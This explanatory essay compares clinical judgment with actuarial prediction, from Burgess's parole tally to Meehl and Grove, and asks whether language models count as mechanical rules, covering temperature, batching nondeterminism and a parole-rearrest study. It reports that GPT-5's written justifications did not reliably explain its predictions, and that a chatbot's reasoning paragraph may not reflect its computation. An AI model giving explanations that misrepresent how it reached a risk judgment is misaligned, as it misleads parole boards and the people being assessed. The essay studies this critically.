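# Do language models judge people like a statistical rule, like a clinician, or like neither?

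## Clinical judgment, statistical rules and the broken-leg problem

Clinical judgment and mechanical prediction are two ways of forecasting what a person will do from facts about them. In clinical judgment, an expert combines the facts mentally, without an explicit rule. Mechanical prediction uses a rule fixed in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. If the rule comes from the recorded outcomes of past cases, as an insurer's tables do, the prediction is also actuarial. Psychologists have compared experts with rules since the 1920s, on parolees, psychiatric patients, students and others, and the experts have rarely been more accurate. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt the same tasks, but neither description fits them neatly. A model computes its answer, but its input can be an ordinary written case history and its output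 can include reasons.

Parole is the oldest example. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Pennsylvania's system, in which the parole board considers prisoners with a maximum term of two years or longer once they have served half of it. Suppose a 34-year-old man has served three years of a six-year maximum for burglary. He has two earlier convictions, a welding certificate from the prison workshop, a sister who has offered him a room, and a guard's note on file about a fight in his first winter.

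A prisoner's parole file mentions a certificate, a sister and a fight in prison. A clerk scores him on a table of factors, including one point for his age, one for his trade and none for his record, and gets a total of 11 out of 21. Of past prisoners with 11 points, 30 percent broke their parole, so the clerk writes down 30 percent. The table does not take his sister into account. A psychologist reads the same file, talks to the man for an hour, decides that he fought because he was still adjusting to prison and that his sister will steady him, and tells the board that he will probably manage. A chatbot given the file as prose and asked for a probability returns 35 percent, with a paragraph that mentions the certificate, the sister and the fight. If it is given the same file again, it may return 30 or 40 percent.

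Anyone can check the clerk's sum, but even the psychologist can't say exactly how much the sister affected their judgment. The chatbot's paragraph reads like the psychologist's reasoning, but the chatbot produced the 35 through arithmetic on billions of fixed numbers, which the paragraph may or may not describe.

### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl (1920–2003), a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the terms in which expert judgment and statistical rules are still compared. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl came to psychology through the Freudian school and then trained under a behaviourist faculty strongly opposed to it. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which grew out of lectures he had begun in 1947, Meehl asked a narrow question: when a decision has a small set of possible outcomes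 and the data about the person are fixed, do actuarial rules or clinical judgments predict the outcome more accurately?

Only narrow questions qualify, such as "Will he break parole?", which has a yes-or-no answer. For open-ended questions such as "What is troubling this patient?", Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable.

Meehl also insisted on separating the kind of data from the way someone combines them. A psychologist's impression that a prisoner is hostile is clinical data, but once the psychologist records it as "4 out of 5", a formula can add it to other numbers. A personality test produces objective data, but a psychologist may look over the scores and form a hunch. People who defend clinical judgment often defend its data, such as long interviews and trained observation, while Meehl's question concerns only the next step, when a person or a formula combines the facts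 into one prediction.

Jack Sawyer, another psychologist, turned this distinction into a grid in a 1966 review of 45 studies. Collection is clinical when a person's judgment affects what is recorded, and mechanical when a test or form produces the same entry whoever administers it. Likewise, combination is clinical when a person uses judgment to combine the data, and mechanical when a rule gives the same result whoever applies it.

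| | Clinical combination | Mechanical combination |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinical collection** | A psychiatrist interviews a patient and forms an opinion | Staff rate a patient on set traits and a formula adds up the ratings |
| **Mechanical collection** | A psychologist studies a sheet of test scores and forms an opinion | An equation combines a test score with school grades |

Sawyer's full scheme also had rows for cases with both kinds of data. He found that mechanical combination was at least as good as clinical combination however the data were collected, and he concluded that clinicians help most by supplying judgments for a formula to combine.

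A formula needs machine-readable data. In 1954 that meant numbers and ticked boxes, and somebody had to record the patient's details that way. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, so the stock of machine-readable facts keeps growing. The guard's note and the sister's offer no longer need a human reader, but it is far from clear which column of Sawyer's grid a language model belongs in.

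Some of Meehl's contemporaries doubted that statistics about past cases could apply to a single person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he either will or won't, and the causes lie in the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument in 1952. He said that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's table, since both rest on what happened to other people. On Recht's reading, Meehl ended up between the two but closer to Hill. Allport is right that the delinquent will either offend again or not, but his objection offers no method to someone who has to decide whether to release him.

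### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction back to a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess listed 21 factors, including the type of offence, the sentence, the man's age, his previous offences and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

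Prison psychiatrists had also sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives the results for two of them. When predicting that a man would keep to his parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. Burgess's count, with a cutoff of ten favourable factors, was right 86 percent of the time. For predictions of failure, the first psychiatrist was right 30 percent of the time, and the second psychiatrist and the count were each right 51 percent of the time.

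Accounts of the study differ on details. Recht reports 1,000 men and two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl report 3,000 men and three psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl attribute the smaller number to an error in Meehl's own book, probably made because 1,000 cases came from each of three prisons. They also say the psychiatrists were slightly better than a clerk's tally at predicting success, which Recht's percentages don't support, and markedly worse at predicting failure, which his percentages support for only one of the two psychiatrists. Despite these differences, the main result is the same. The tally did about as well as trained psychiatrists or better, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizeable fraction undecided.

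Burgess's rule was also crude. He did not try to find the best weights, and according to Grove and Meehl, expert opinion determined which factors counted as favourable. Strictly, then, the tally alone is mechanical and becomes actuarial only when someone pairs each total with the failure rate among past parolees who had that total.

The psychiatrists may have overlooked some of the 21 factors, although all of them were available. Later studies gave the experts better conditions. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of freshmen's grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, a preliminary interviewer's notes, a vocational interest inventory, a personality inventory, further tests, and an eight-page form about the student's hobbies and home, and they also interviewed the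 student themselves. The counsellors and the equation did about equally well for women, but the equation did better for men, by 8 percent of predicted variance.

Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia belongs in the top right cell of Sawyer's grid. Her scale had 30 items, several of them impressionistic (one contrasted "anal-erotic" with "oral-erotic" character), and she set the weights by judgment from earlier research. The psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. Grove and Meehl report that the scale was right for 90 percent of the 56 patients who went into remission and for 85 percent of the 139 who did not improve, while the staff were right for 52 and 49 percent. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right for roughly 81 percent and the staff for roughly 45 percent. A staff meeting had also decided how well each patient had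 done, which probably made the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were. Wittman's information was as subjective as anything the psychiatrists used, so the difference in accuracy must come largely from how the information was combined.

### Two meta-analyses

Meehl had about 20 such studies in 1954. William Grove later collected 136, containing 617 comparisons, for a meta-analysis. He and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and he published it in full with four colleagues in 2000. The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, treatment outcomes, success in training, parole violation, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. Grove left out any study in which the experts and the rule made predictions about different people, because one side might have had the easier cases. This also removed studies in which clinicians, but not the rule, could decline to make a prediction.

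He included unfair comparisons in which the clinicians had more information than the formula. In most of the studies, the clinicians had everything the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. This bias can only help the clinicians, so it can't explain a win for the formula.

For each study, Grove took the median difference between clinical and mechanical accuracy on a common scale, and counted a gap of at least 0.1 as a win for the more accurate method. A gap of that size corresponds to a hit rate of 60 percent against 50, or a correlation with the outcome of .57 against .50. Recht puts the threshold at about five percentage points, half of what Grove and Meehl's own example implies. By Grove's standard, Grove and Meehl count 64 studies (47 percent) for the mechanical method, 64 (47 percent) as roughly equal and 8 (6 percent) for the clinicians. Recht's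 percentages for the 2000 version are 46, 48 and just under 6, as would happen if one study moved from the mechanical group to the roughly equal group.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006, confined to predictions by mental health practitioners. Their strictest sample had 48 results. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52 percent of them, clinical judgment did better in 10 percent, and the two were comparable in 38 percent. Using the statistical method improved accuracy by 13 percent on average.

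Experts hardly ever beat a formula, even with extra information, but they were about as accurate as the formula in nearly half of Grove's studies. The summary people sometimes give, "formulas beat experts", is therefore too strong. Grove and Meehl add that a tie should go to the formula because it is generally cheaper, which is a reasonable argument about cost rather than accuracy.

One of Grove's main aims was to find areas where clinicians do better, but he found none. The eight studies that the clinicians won had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of sampling error and the clinicians' extra information. Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the rule. The type of rule mattered somewhat. Weighted sums did best, and simple unweighted counts like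 Burgess's did less well. Formulas in which one cue (any piece of information about the person) changes the meaning of another gained only about two percentage points once Grove and Meehl set aside one very large study.

### Professor Glotz's broken leg

Why should a simple sum do so well? Recht thinks the answer lies in the scoring, and that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". Evaluators compare forecasters on their average score over many people. Take all the prisoners whose records are identical on every recorded fact, and let *r* be the share of them who go on to violate parole. A forecaster with nothing but the record to go on has no basis for treating these men differently, so he gives each the same probability *p*. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, his average penalty is

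r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

and this is smallest when *p* equals *r*. If he may only answer yes or no, he does best by naming whichever outcome is more common in the group. Either way the best forecast is a function of a rate, and finding rates is what an actuarial rule is for. Recht's name for this is metrical determinism: the choice of yardstick has already settled which procedure will win.

The argument has two limits. First, nobody knows *r* until afterwards, so in practice a rule has to use the rate from earlier prisoners, on the assumption that the new ones resemble them. Second, the argument covers only a forecaster who is confined to the record. Someone who knows a relevant fact missing from the record can do better.

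Meehl recognized this and illustrated it with a famous example. According to an actuarial table, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, and anyone who knows about his would be right to put the probability near zero. A broken-leg exception is a rare fact, absent from the formula, that makes its prediction plainly wrong for a particular person.

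Most of the case for human discretion rests on examples of this kind. Meehl did not deny that clinicians could spot them, but he held that their successes and failures in doing so could be counted. A clinician who overrides the table is also making a prediction, and over enough cases we can check whether overriding it helped.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so do worse than if they had left the formula alone. The professor's broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from the table, because no one disputes that it is broken and a fresh fracture nearly always keeps a man at home. Mental health professionals seldom have a fact like that. They may know that a patient seemed sincere or has a supportive sister, but it is hard to say how often such facts go with a good outcome once the formula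 has accounted for age and record. A fact that seems to justify departing from the formula but does not improve the prediction is called a pseudo-exception.

An invented example shows how easily departures from a formula go wrong. A formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 prisoners and gets 80 right. A psychologist reviews the predictions and reverses 20. She catches eight of the formula's errors, twice as many as she would catch on average by choosing at random. But the other 12 predictions she reversed had been correct, so the total falls from 80 to 76, though she will remember the eight she caught. Her reversals raise the total only if more than half of them are right, which becomes harder as the formula gets more accurate.

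Exceptions are still real. A formula that ignored the broken leg would be wrong about the professor every Friday until the leg healed. The practical question is whether a judge of any kind can distinguish a real exception, like the leg, from a detail that only looks like one, like the sister. This question is especially pressing for language models, because their input is the full story, which can contain both.

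### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct answers is a crude way to compare forecasters, and studies of language models mostly use finer measures. An example with five invented parolees shows how these measures work. Two forecasters give a probability for each parolee. They rank the parolees' risk in the same order, but the second forecaster's probabilities are all half the first's.

| Parolee | Violated? | First forecast | Squared error | Second forecast | Squared error |
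|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| B | no | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| D | no | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| E | no | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Discrimination is the ability to rank people correctly, and it is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Here, the two violators (A and C) and three non-violators (B, D and E) make six pairs. A ranks above all three non-violators, and C ranks above D and E but below B, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Both forecasters score 0.83 because halving every number doesn't change the order.

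Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 people a 30 percent chance of violating, about 30 of them should go on to violate. Five people are too few to check this properly, but the averages differ. Two of the five violated, which is 40 percent. The first forecaster's probabilities average 40 percent and the second's average only 20, so the second understated the risk by half, an error the AUC does not measure.

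The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better, and both faults raise it. The first forecaster scores 0.14 (0.70 divided by 5) and the second scores 0.215. Someone who gave all five people 0.40 would get the average exactly right but would not distinguish between them, and would have an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. Whether 0.14 is good depends on how common the outcome is, so it is useful to compare it with the score of a constant forecast.

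Yes-or-no accuracy hides some of this. Suppose a board detains anyone above 0.45. Under the first set of forecasts, it rightly detains A, wrongly detains B and misses C. Under the second, it detains nobody and misses both violators. Both sets rank people the same way and lead to three correct decisions out of five, but the mistakes fall on different people. Something similar seems to happen in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to how readily each calls a case positive, and bases the choice between them on the benefit of a correct positive diagnosis and the harm of a false one. Some of the apparent differences in judgment in the older hit-rate studies could likewise come from people using different thresholds.

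### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program splits the prompt (the prisoner's file and the request for a probability) into tokens and feeds them to a large network of fixed numerical weights, which computes a score for every token that could come next. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If "yes" has a probability of 60 percent and "no" 40 percent at a temperature of 1, the split is about 69 to 31 at 0.5 and about 55 to 45 at 2, and close to zero the program picks "yes" almost every time. The random draw is one reason the same file can get an estimate of 35 percent on one run and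 40 percent on the next, a variation known as run-to-run noise. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. They produce it token by token in the same way, so an early draw can change everything after it.

The weights come from training, in which developers first adjust them to improve the network's predictions of the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, or on tasks with checkable results. Ordinarily no step uses a table recording which parolees violated, which is what the makers of a points table start from. The text does contain a good deal about parole, such as criminology papers with violation rates, court opinions, newspaper stories about the released man who killed someone, and novels. All of it can influence the answer, in proportions that nobody set and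 nobody can simply look up. The clerk's 30 percent is the failure rate of a group of past prisoners, whereas the chatbot's 35 percent isn't the rate for any such group. The chatbot's figure may still be close to the true rate, or closer than the clerk's, but the only way to find out is to collect many such answers and compare them with what the prisoners went on to do.

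## Whether a fixed but opaque language model counts as a mechanical rule

The chatbot's 35 percent comes from arithmetic on fixed numbers, so the estimate seems as mechanical as the clerk's 30 percent. Whether it counts as mechanical depends on definitions that psychologists wrote with tables, equations and early computer programs in mind.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave the strictest definition in their 1989 *Science* article. The actuarial method removes the human judge, and its conclusions "rest solely on empirically established relations" between the data and the outcome. They warned that a computer can also automate a clinician's habits. If a programmer makes it print "dependency traits" after a certain test response because a clinician would have written that, the printout is automatic but not actuarial. Grove and Meehl defined the wider class of mechanical methods less strictly. The predictions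 must be "precisely reproducible" but need not be the best available. Grove's full 2000 meta-analysis also calls mechanical predictions "100% reproducible" and adds that applying a finished rule takes no expert judgment.

Four criteria come out of these definitions and the practice around them:

- Fixed: someone settles the rule before the case arrives.
- Repeatable: the same input always gives the same output.
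- Outcome-based: the weights come from what happened to earlier people.
- Checked: someone has measured the rule's accuracy on people who played no part in making it.

A rule is mechanical if it is fixed and repeatable, and also actuarial if it is based on outcomes. Checking its accuracy on new cases is more a condition for trusting the rule than part of its definition. The check matters because weights fitted to one group usually predict somewhat less accurately in the next. Grove and Meehl thought it would be easy, since a trainee or clerk could tally a formula's hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases.

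### Four systems against the four criteria

| | Fixed | Repeatable | Outcome-based | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points table with violation rates** | Yes | Yes | The rates are; Burgess's points were not | If someone follows later parolees |
| **Gradient-boosted model** | Yes, once trained | Yes, on the same software and hardware | Yes | Usually, on cases held back from training |
| **Language model with frozen weights, temperature zero** | Yes, if the prompt is fixed too | Nearly | No | Only if someone runs the study |
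| **Consumer chatbot with memory and silent updates** | No | No | No | Only for the version tested |

A gradient-boosted model, a common statistical model for tabular records, consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. One tree might lower the risk for men over 30 with a trade, and another might raise it for men who fought in their first year. The forecast combines the contributions of all the trees. A model with 500 trees of eight branches each contains 4,000 such contributions, too many for anyone to survey at a glance. It is still as actuarial as an insurer's table if its training data are past prisoners and their outcomes.

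An opaque rule can therefore still be mechanical. Grove counted artificial intelligence and pattern recognition programs as mechanical in his meta-analysis, and a clerk can apply a table without knowing why it works. Recht, however, includes in clinical judgment decisions that clinicians can't cleanly explain and that may therefore be hard to turn into an algorithm. These two properties tend to go together in people, but not in a language model. Nobody can say in a few sentences why its answer was 35, yet a program already carries out every step of its calculation.

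Opacity does make a rule's flaws harder to find. Anyone reading a points table would notice if it added a point for being born in winter. A similar absurdity in a language model may come to light only when someone tests the model on many cases, so users of a less readable rule depend more on testing.

Some older rules also meet one criterion but not another. Wittman's scale for electroshock patients was fixed and repeatable, but she set its weights by judgment. Recht gives the example of a tax credit, where a program applies income thresholds that a legislature chose. Technology companies' prediction systems are based on outcomes but do not stay fixed for long, because the companies constantly retrain them on new data about outcomes. They have good reason to retrain, since some medical risk assessments, according to Recht, lose their accuracy within years but remain unchanged for decades.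 A frozen language model can become outdated in the same way, because its training text ends at some date.

With a language model, the rule includes the prompt, the temperature and the software that runs the model, as well as the weights. Researchers have to settle all of these before seeing the cases. A researcher who tries five wordings of the prompt on the same parolees and keeps the most accurate one has fitted the rule to those parolees, and has to test it on different ones.

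A consumer chatbot does not qualify as a fixed rule, because both its input and the model itself can change between uses. If it stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts, two people who paste in the same file are giving it different inputs. The notes may include, for example, that one of them works for the defence. The provider can also replace the model without telling anyone. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warns developers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes, though this would be of little use to a person typing into the app.

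### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score, which removes the random draw. Commercial services can still give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and a slightly different order can change the last digits of the scores.

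*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to the number of prompts a server processes at once. To save time, the server groups several users' prompts into a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A prisoner's file can thus get a different answer because more people were using the service that minute. Many people had blamed the parallel design of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, on the theory that the order of the additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The paper shows that this explanation mostly fails for language models, because repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

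The same post measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", submitted 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

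Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, doesn't remove the variation from batching. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that batching changes the scores before sampling, which is the only step the seed controls. People who run their own model can remedy this with SGLang, a program for serving models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's makers built the Thinking Machines method into it.

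Rounding would seldom change a model's one-word verdict about a person, and the people at risk are those the model places near even odds. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a very small model over 32,640 next-token choices, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The leading token changed 62 times, always where the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, that gap means a split of about 51 to 49. In a coarser number format that many deployed models use, the shifts in scores were eight times larger, but only about one in a thousand was big enough to overturn a 59 to 41 split.

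In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that a token's probability varied noticeably between runs when it was between 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly at all when it was close to 0 or 1. The pattern held across four models, on chips from Nvidia and Huawei. Forecasts about parole mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.9.

Batching is much more likely to change a long answer than a single word. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier measurements in which it changed between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens. If 0.3 percent of tokens change, independently of one another, a 300-token explanation has a 59 percent chance of containing at least one change. In their own test on school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of answers differed in at least one place when problems were processed in batches rather than singly. Retraining the model to separate its leading scores more widely reduced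 this to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. A different word usually doesn't change the conclusion, but it can. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, small early differences can grow into different chains and affect accuracy.

Despite this variation, a frozen model at temperature zero is a mechanical rule, not a clinician. The variation is a fault in how the rule is carried out, and engineers know how to remove it. Similarly, a points table is still a mechanical rule if a clerk sometimes adds up a column wrongly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software switches between a few fixed orders of addition. The same operation showed no variation on Apple's graphics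 software. Researchers have separately measured how much judgments of people vary in practice by resubmitting disability and violence-risk cases.

Repeatability is also limited, because it holds only when the input is identical, character for character. A perfectly repeatable model may still answer differently if the guard writes "scuffle" instead of "fight" in the note.

### One prisoner in every cell

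For one group of prisoners with identical records, the best forecast is the group's own violation rate. Recht's full derivation adds up many such groups. Suppose *n*ₓ of *N* prisoners have the record *x*, a fraction *q*ₓ of those violate parole, and all of them get the same forecast *p*ₓ. The average Brier score is then a sum over the different records:

average score = Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) × [*q*ₓ(1 − *p*ₓ)² + (1 − *q*ₓ)*p*ₓ²]

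The part in square brackets is the penalty for one group, and it equals

(*p*ₓ − *q*ₓ)² + *q*ₓ(1 − *q*ₓ)

The first term is the extra penalty for departing from the group's rate. No forecaster can do anything about the second.

Suppose 60 of 100 prisoners have one record and 18 of them violate, while 40 have another and 24 violate. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 give an average squared error of 0.222. A psychologist who keeps the 0.6 but assigns 0.2 to half the first group and 0.4 to the other half, on a hunch unrelated to whether they violate, has an error of 0.228. A model that gives the same file 30 percent on one run and 40 percent on the next loses accuracy in the same way.

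Recht stresses that the result doesn't depend on the Brier score. If releasing a man who violates is three times as bad as holding one who would not have, a board does best by holding everyone whose *q*ₓ is above 25 percent. Changing the scoring changes how the board should use the rate, but the board still needs no other information.

Let *x* be the prisoner's whole file as free text. No two files are word for word the same, so every *n*ₓ is 1 and every *q*ₓ is either 0 or 1, which fits Allport's point that a delinquent either will offend again or won't. The formula still holds, and the best forecast under it is 1 for each man who will violate and 0 for each man who won't. These forecasts would score perfectly, but nobody can compute them until the outcomes are known. The next prisoner's file will match none of the earlier ones, so there is no past rate to look up.

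A tick-box form can have far more possible records than there are people in the data. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 different records. Burgess's 21 factors produce 2,097,152, and he had only 3,000 men. He gave each man one point per favourable factor, which reduced the two million possible records to 22 totals. But this method treats two men with 11 points as alike even though they may share only one favourable factor. Any rule that goes beyond a very small table needs a criterion for which people count as similar.

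Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An actuary could start with the rate for white men aged 75, raise it for Meehl's damaged heart valve, lower it because Meehl doesn't smoke and walks five miles a day, and raise it again for his enlarged heart. Each figure is a correct rate for some group that includes Meehl. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl found this unsatisfactory as stated because stability is a matter of degree.

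The choice of how to measure resemblance can change a forecast a great deal, even when the past outcomes are the same. Suppose a forecast averages the outcomes of three past prisoners, with more weight on those whose files resemble the new one. The first had a supportive sister and violated parole, and the other two kept theirs. If the measure emphasises family and gives them weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the forecast chance of a violation is 0.8 divided by 1.5, or 53 percent. If it emphasises conduct in prison and gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance is 13 percent.

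### What kind of similarity a language model has learned

For a long time, someone had to code free text before a formula could use it. Grove and Meehl describe listing every adjective that means roughly "aggressive" and entering a 1 each time one appears in a delinquent's file. Whoever makes the list decides which texts are alike. Grove and Meehl accepted that coding loses some of a narrative's flavour, but said that whether the lost part helps prediction is a question of fact, and the comparative studies gave no sign that it did.

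A language model doesn't need such a list. Its network converts the file into long sequences of numbers and gives similar answers to files with similar numbers. Because the network was trained to predict text, words that people use in similar contexts, such as "fight" and "scuffle", get similar numbers, which is helpful here. It is less certain that men with supportive sisters get similar numbers to men who keep their parole, because nothing in ordinary training rewards the network for grouping people by what they later did.

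This similarity could still be called actuarial, because the training text includes some real violation rates and the model, like Bradford Hill's doctors, can only draw on what happened to other people. But people don't write about everyone equally, so how often an outcome appears in the text can differ from how often it happens. A released man who kills someone may appear in hundreds of articles, while one who goes to work for thirty years appears in none.

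That makes the model look more like a clinician with enormous second-hand experience and no record of how earlier patients turned out. Researchers who had models assess parole hearings use the label "computational clinical judgment". The label fits the source of the weights well but the procedure less well, because a clinician can't keep her judgment exactly the same across 10,000 files. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's category of automated clinical judgment is a closer fit, although their programmer knew which of the clinician's habits he was copying.

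By these definitions, a frozen language model is mechanical but not actuarial, like Wittman's scale. Such a rule can still be accurate, since Wittman's scale easily outperformed the psychiatric staff. There is reason to expect an outcome-based rule to be accurate because it is built from observed outcomes, but a language model's accuracy has to be demonstrated in each new setting.

An agency can also make the model part of an actuarial rule. Suppose it runs a frozen model on the files of 2,000 past prisoners. The model gives 400 of them a risk between 30 and 40 percent, and 112 of those 400 (28 percent) violated parole. When the model gives the next prisoner a risk of 35 percent, the agency records 28 percent. The cells again contain enough past cases to calculate a rate, because *x* is now the model's answer instead of the file. The model's answer determines which prisoners count as similar,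 as Burgess's sum did, and recorded outcomes supply the rate. The arrangement works only while the model stays the same. If the provider replaces it, the new model may give a 35 to a different sort of prisoner, and the 28 percent would no longer apply.

### Whether averages are a fair test

Recht accepts the mathematics but objects that scoring by averages decides the result in advance. His deeper complaint is that the score leaves out benefits that judges and family doctors often consider but no outcome table records. For the person affected, the effect on their own life matters more than the average.

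Meehl closed his 1954 book with the line that "always the actuary will have the final word", because claims of special insight can be scored for accuracy like any other forecast. He applied this even to a clinician who says only that she is surer this time. If her forecasts on such occasions were less accurate than the actuarial table's, he would ignore her.

Grove and Meehl also argue that frequencies are a sensible guide even for somebody who cares about only one outcome. In their example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and offers him two revolvers, one with a single cartridge in its six chambers and one with five. The prisoner will never repeat the choice, so there is no average over his own trials, but anyone who wants to live would take the revolver with one cartridge.

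This seems right as a defence of counting accuracy, but Recht's point about values still holds. A board that sends a dying man home to his family despite a 40 percent risk may fully accept the forecast and still think release is the decent thing. A better Brier score has no bearing on that judgment, whether the forecast comes from a table, a psychologist or a language model.

When a model's answer includes a claim to special insight, Meehl's test is easier to run than it was with clinicians. Grove and Meehl acknowledged that experts depart from a formula partly because they notice something unusual and partly because they weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, and that this inconsistency could hide real skill at noticing what is unusual. They knew of no study that had separated the two. With a repeatable model, a researcher can delete the sentence about the sister, run the file again and measure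 how far the forecast moves. The researcher could do this for every prisoner with a supportive relative and compare both sets of forecasts with what the prisoners went on to do, which would show whether including that information made the forecasts better or worse.

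## Seven models read parole hearings

The most direct test of language models against an actuarial formula is probably one on parole, which was also the subject of Burgess's tally in 1928. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) prompted seven models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. They compared the predictions with those of a tabular baseline, a statistical model trained on 91 administrative variables from each of 4,000 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the baseline without any training on arrest outcomes, but its justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

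The paper is forthcoming, and its abstract has no accuracy figures for GPT-5, the baseline or the other six models, so it is unclear how large GPT-5's lead was.

Later arrests are a harder test of a model's parole recommendations than agreement with officials. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compared the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if officials don't base their decisions on risk, because a model that agrees with them repeats their mistakes. New York's parole board apparently didn't base its decisions on risk. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, estimated that in 2015 the board could have released the same number of men, with 10 percent of them rearrested within three years instead of 33 percent, by choosing those at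 lowest risk.

### The formula GPT-5 had to beat

The 2026 baseline closely resembles the formula behind that New York estimate and may well be the same one, though the abstract does not identify the baseline's formula. The New York formula used 91 variables and the records of 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015. The variables include age, race, sentence, prison, time served and counts of earlier arrests by type of offence. They do not include whether a man had a job offer or a supportive sister, or what he said about his crime.

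The New York formula blends three statistical methods. The first, a random forest, averages 1,000 decision trees, each built from random selections of the variables. The second adds up 50 small trees. The third, the LASSO, is a weighted sum that drops variables of little use. Laqueur and Copus split the men into ten groups, fitted the blend to nine of them and made forecasts for the tenth. They repeated this for each group, so every man's forecast came from a version fitted without his outcome. On average, the random forest got 46 percent of the weight, the LASSO 34 percent and the small trees 20 percent.

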